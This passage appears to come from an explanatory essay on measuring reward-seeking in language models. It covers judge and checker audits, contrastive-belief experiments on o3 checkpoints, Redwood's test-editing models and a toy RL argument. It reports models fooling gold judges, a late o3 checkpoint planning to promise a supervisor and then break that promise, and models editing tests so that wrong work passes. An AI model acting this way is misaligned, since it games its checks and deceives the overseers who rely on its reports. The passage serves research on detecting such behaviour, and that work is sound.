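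This risk is greatest when both the checker and the audit are language models. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a finding that nine leading model judges provide about as much independent information as two. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but if they shared most of their mistakes, it would be much less accurate. The survey also describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These models learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, which was meant to measure the answers' true quality.

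Audits made by a program can mislead in other ways. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and Ray replaced it with a stricter one that accepted none. The stricter checker rejected none of the 40 correct answers in the test, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for the original. It might therefore reject correct answers written in other formats. Another program rejected all 80 faulty commands it received, but Ray noticed that it had been unable to read any of them.

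An audit may apply its standard perfectly and still have the wrong standard. Gupta and Joshi report on training that scored answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A strong judge applied the criteria reliably throughout, but judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. Auditing whether the answers met the rubric would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the rubric.

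## A test of whether OpenAI's o3 follows its grader

A model that aims to please a reliable grader passes an audit as easily as a truthful one. Telling them apart requires cases where the grader and other people want different things. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built such cases for versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of text beside the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, because a model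 can learn which answers score well without representing a grader.

### Beliefs trained in, not stated in the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt, as in the odd-number example, would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. A model that sides with the user because it expects the real grader to check for this is still reward-seeking, but it would appear loyal to the user in the test.

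The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, the technique that Slocum and colleagues used to teach a model a false baking temperature. For each preference, they used about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models responded, because the model might otherwise have imitated that behaviour without caring who rewarded it.

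### Why the test needs two parties and two copies

Suppose the documents teach a model that the grader rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in Python, over longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar case from early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions. To rule out this inference, the documents have to describe the other party as having the opposite preference.

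One trained copy still isn't enough. If it writes comprehensions 80% of the time, it may have done so before. The researchers therefore trained a second copy with the two preferences swapped and measured the difference:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$. In the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second, their preferences are swapped. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second does so 70% of the time, the gap is only 10 points, and most of the first copy's 80% was habit.

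The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it. Besides comprehensions, the researchers used two more style choices that also have no right answer: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches its errors or stops.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version, not the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had only partly overcome this. The version had still shifted towards users compared with the original. A change between two versions of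 a model therefore seems to be more reliable evidence than the gap in a single version.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers tested four *checkpoints*, versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of style and two directions.

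Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results on two others were mixed, and the researchers don't know why.

The rise might occur because later checkpoints remember the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps don't rule this out. If a model had always leaned slightly towards the grader and been neutral between users and leadership, better memory would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

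They then tested honesty instead of style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
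|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it then kept its promise even though the leadership in those documents preferred a finished task. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

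The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The researchers say they picked one transcript from the promise task as an illustration. In it, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that the tests would fail without the tool, and that it would make the promise and break it.

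### Models trained to exploit their tests

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks where they could edit the tests. Both learned to change the tests instead of solving the task, so incorrect work was accepted. Højmark and colleagues measured these models with the same invented documents. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 in the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

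Redwood's staff had already judged that GPT-OSS-120B had absorbed this training more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the model changed its coding style to suit the grader. OpenAI gave GPT-OSS-120B safety training before releasing it, but that didn't remove the model's lean towards the grader, which had a starting figure of 33 points.

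### Doubts about the measurement

The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked reliably, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. A gap of zero in a new model could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't learn or recall what the documents said.

This makes a failed replication hard to interpret. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after its training with an automatic checker, and did not find the effect. Helff and colleagues had likewise found no shortcuts in two Olmo-3 models trained this way, so perhaps that training was too light to produce reward-seeking. Either way, the evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, and only two checkpoints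 were tested for honesty.

The documents may also have side effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* acknowledges that the researchers did not broadly compare the original models with the trained copies on unrelated prompts. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could favour one party in every measurement. But all the checkpoints learned from the same documents, so this is a poor explanation for a gap that grows between them.

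One reader asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses such measurements in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the invented documents. One of the researchers largely agreed, and thinks the documents might stop working on models that are better at noticing their own false beliefs.

A small grader gap wouldn't show that a model serves its users, either, because the experiment compared only four parties and the model might follow something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally.

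### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant for comparing and testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

One such argument is that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader can help on many different tasks. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to show how this could happen. On each type of task, the model reasons about the grader with probability $p$ and then earns an average reward of $s_R$. Otherwise it relies on skills specific to that task and earns $s_i$. If $p$ is the same for all $N$ types of task, the average reward is

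$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_i\,\big]$$

In the simplest case, where all the $s_i$ start equal and everything is equally easy to learn, training pushes the log-odds of $p$ and of each $s_i$ by

$$p(1-p)(s_R - s_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1-p)\,s_i(1-s_i)}{N}$$

Every task adds to the push towards reasoning about the grader, but each local skill improves only when its own task comes up. Suppose the model reasons about the grader 1% of the time, and this gets an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for local skills. With one type of task, the push on the local skill is at first 70 times as strong as the push towards reasoning about the grader. The skill soon gets as much reward, and reasoning about the grader no longer has an advantage. With 70 types of task, the two pushes start out equal, and with 1,000, the push towards reasoning about the grader is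 14 times as strong. If the model starts by reasoning about the grader only 0.1% of the time, the pushes are equal at 700 types of task.

The argument assumes that reasoning about the grader earns more reward at first, and that this habit carries over to other tasks at least as well as local skills do. It also treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and reports simulations, not experiments on language models. One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since knowing what the grader wants doesn't solve the problem. The post considers a version where local skill also raises the reward for reward-seeking, and reward-seeking prevails more easily in that version.

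Another objection is that honest skills such as arithmetic also work across many tasks. In question-answering, working out what is true is a general strategy too. Varied questions would then favour both truth-seeking and reward-seeking over memorised answers, and the grader's systematic errors would give reward-seeking its advantage over truth-seeking.

There is some evidence that reward can spread traits it doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes 20 steps of training on school mathematics, with rewards only for correct answers. The experiment tracked features in one of the model's layers and kept the layers up to that point fixed, so the features could change only because the model wrote different answers. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, accurately predicted the changes. In this setup, the equation predicts that a trait spreads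 to the extent that it goes along with success. None of the tracked features was reward-seeking, however.

### A matching test for an answerer

The o3 experiments measured coding style and honesty about actions, not answers to factual questions. Adapting them requires some care, because documents about a grader can also change what a model believes about the facts. If thousands of documents describe an answer key that gives Sydney as Australia's capital, the model may come to believe it. One design that reduces this risk is:

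1. Collect questions about geography and health where a popular belief is false and the model answered correctly before it was trained with a grader.
2. Train copy A on documents in which the grader accepts popular beliefs about geography but follows experts on health. Train copy B on the reverse. In both sets, users and developers want true answers, and the documents state that popular beliefs are often wrong without mentioning any of the test questions.
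3. Ask both copies all the questions without mentioning a grader.
4. Compare how often the copies give the popular wrong answer when they believe the grader accepts it and when they believe the grader accepts the truth.

Each question appears in both conditions, and both copies learn about equally flawed graders. Unlike in the o3 experiments, what users and developers want stays the same, so a copy has no reason to think they want the false answer. The percentages below are invented to show four possible outcomes.

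| Wrong answers when the grader accepts the popular belief | Wrong answers when the grader accepts the truth | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | The answerer follows the grader |
| 5% | 5% | It gives true answers whatever the grader rewards, or it didn't use what it learned |
| 60% | 60% | It learned errors from its labels and repeats them regardless of the grader |
| 5% | 60% | It acts against the grader, perhaps because it suspects a test |

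The first outcome needs a check that the documents haven't changed the model's beliefs. A researcher could ask the copy to plan a visit to Australia's parliament. If it names Sydney as the capital but sends the visitor to Canberra, it still represents the truth. If it sends the visitor to Sydney, the documents may have taught it a falsehood, and its answer isn't evidence of reward-seeking.

For the second outcome, the researcher should ask each copy what the grader rewards, and run the same test on a model deliberately trained to please graders. If that model shows no gap either, the test has failed. Detecting a small gap also takes many questions. A researcher would need about 430 in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of wrong answers from a 10% rate.

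The third outcome shows why a small gap alone doesn't establish truthfulness. Yue and Vance's model refused to name former capitals because of a pattern in its rewards, and it may have had no beliefs about a grader. Such a model would make the same mistakes in both copies. Running the test before and after training with the grader would show whether that training changed the gap, the error rate or both.

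Measuring the gap doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a version of the test could cover questions nobody can check. One copy would learn that the grader accepts a disputed claim, and the other that the grader rejects it. If their answers changed to match, at least one copy would be wrong, though the researcher wouldn't know which. A model might reasonably treat an expert grader's opinion as evidence, so the documents would have to describe a grader whose verdicts on such claims are arbitrary. If the two copies agreed, both could still be wrong.
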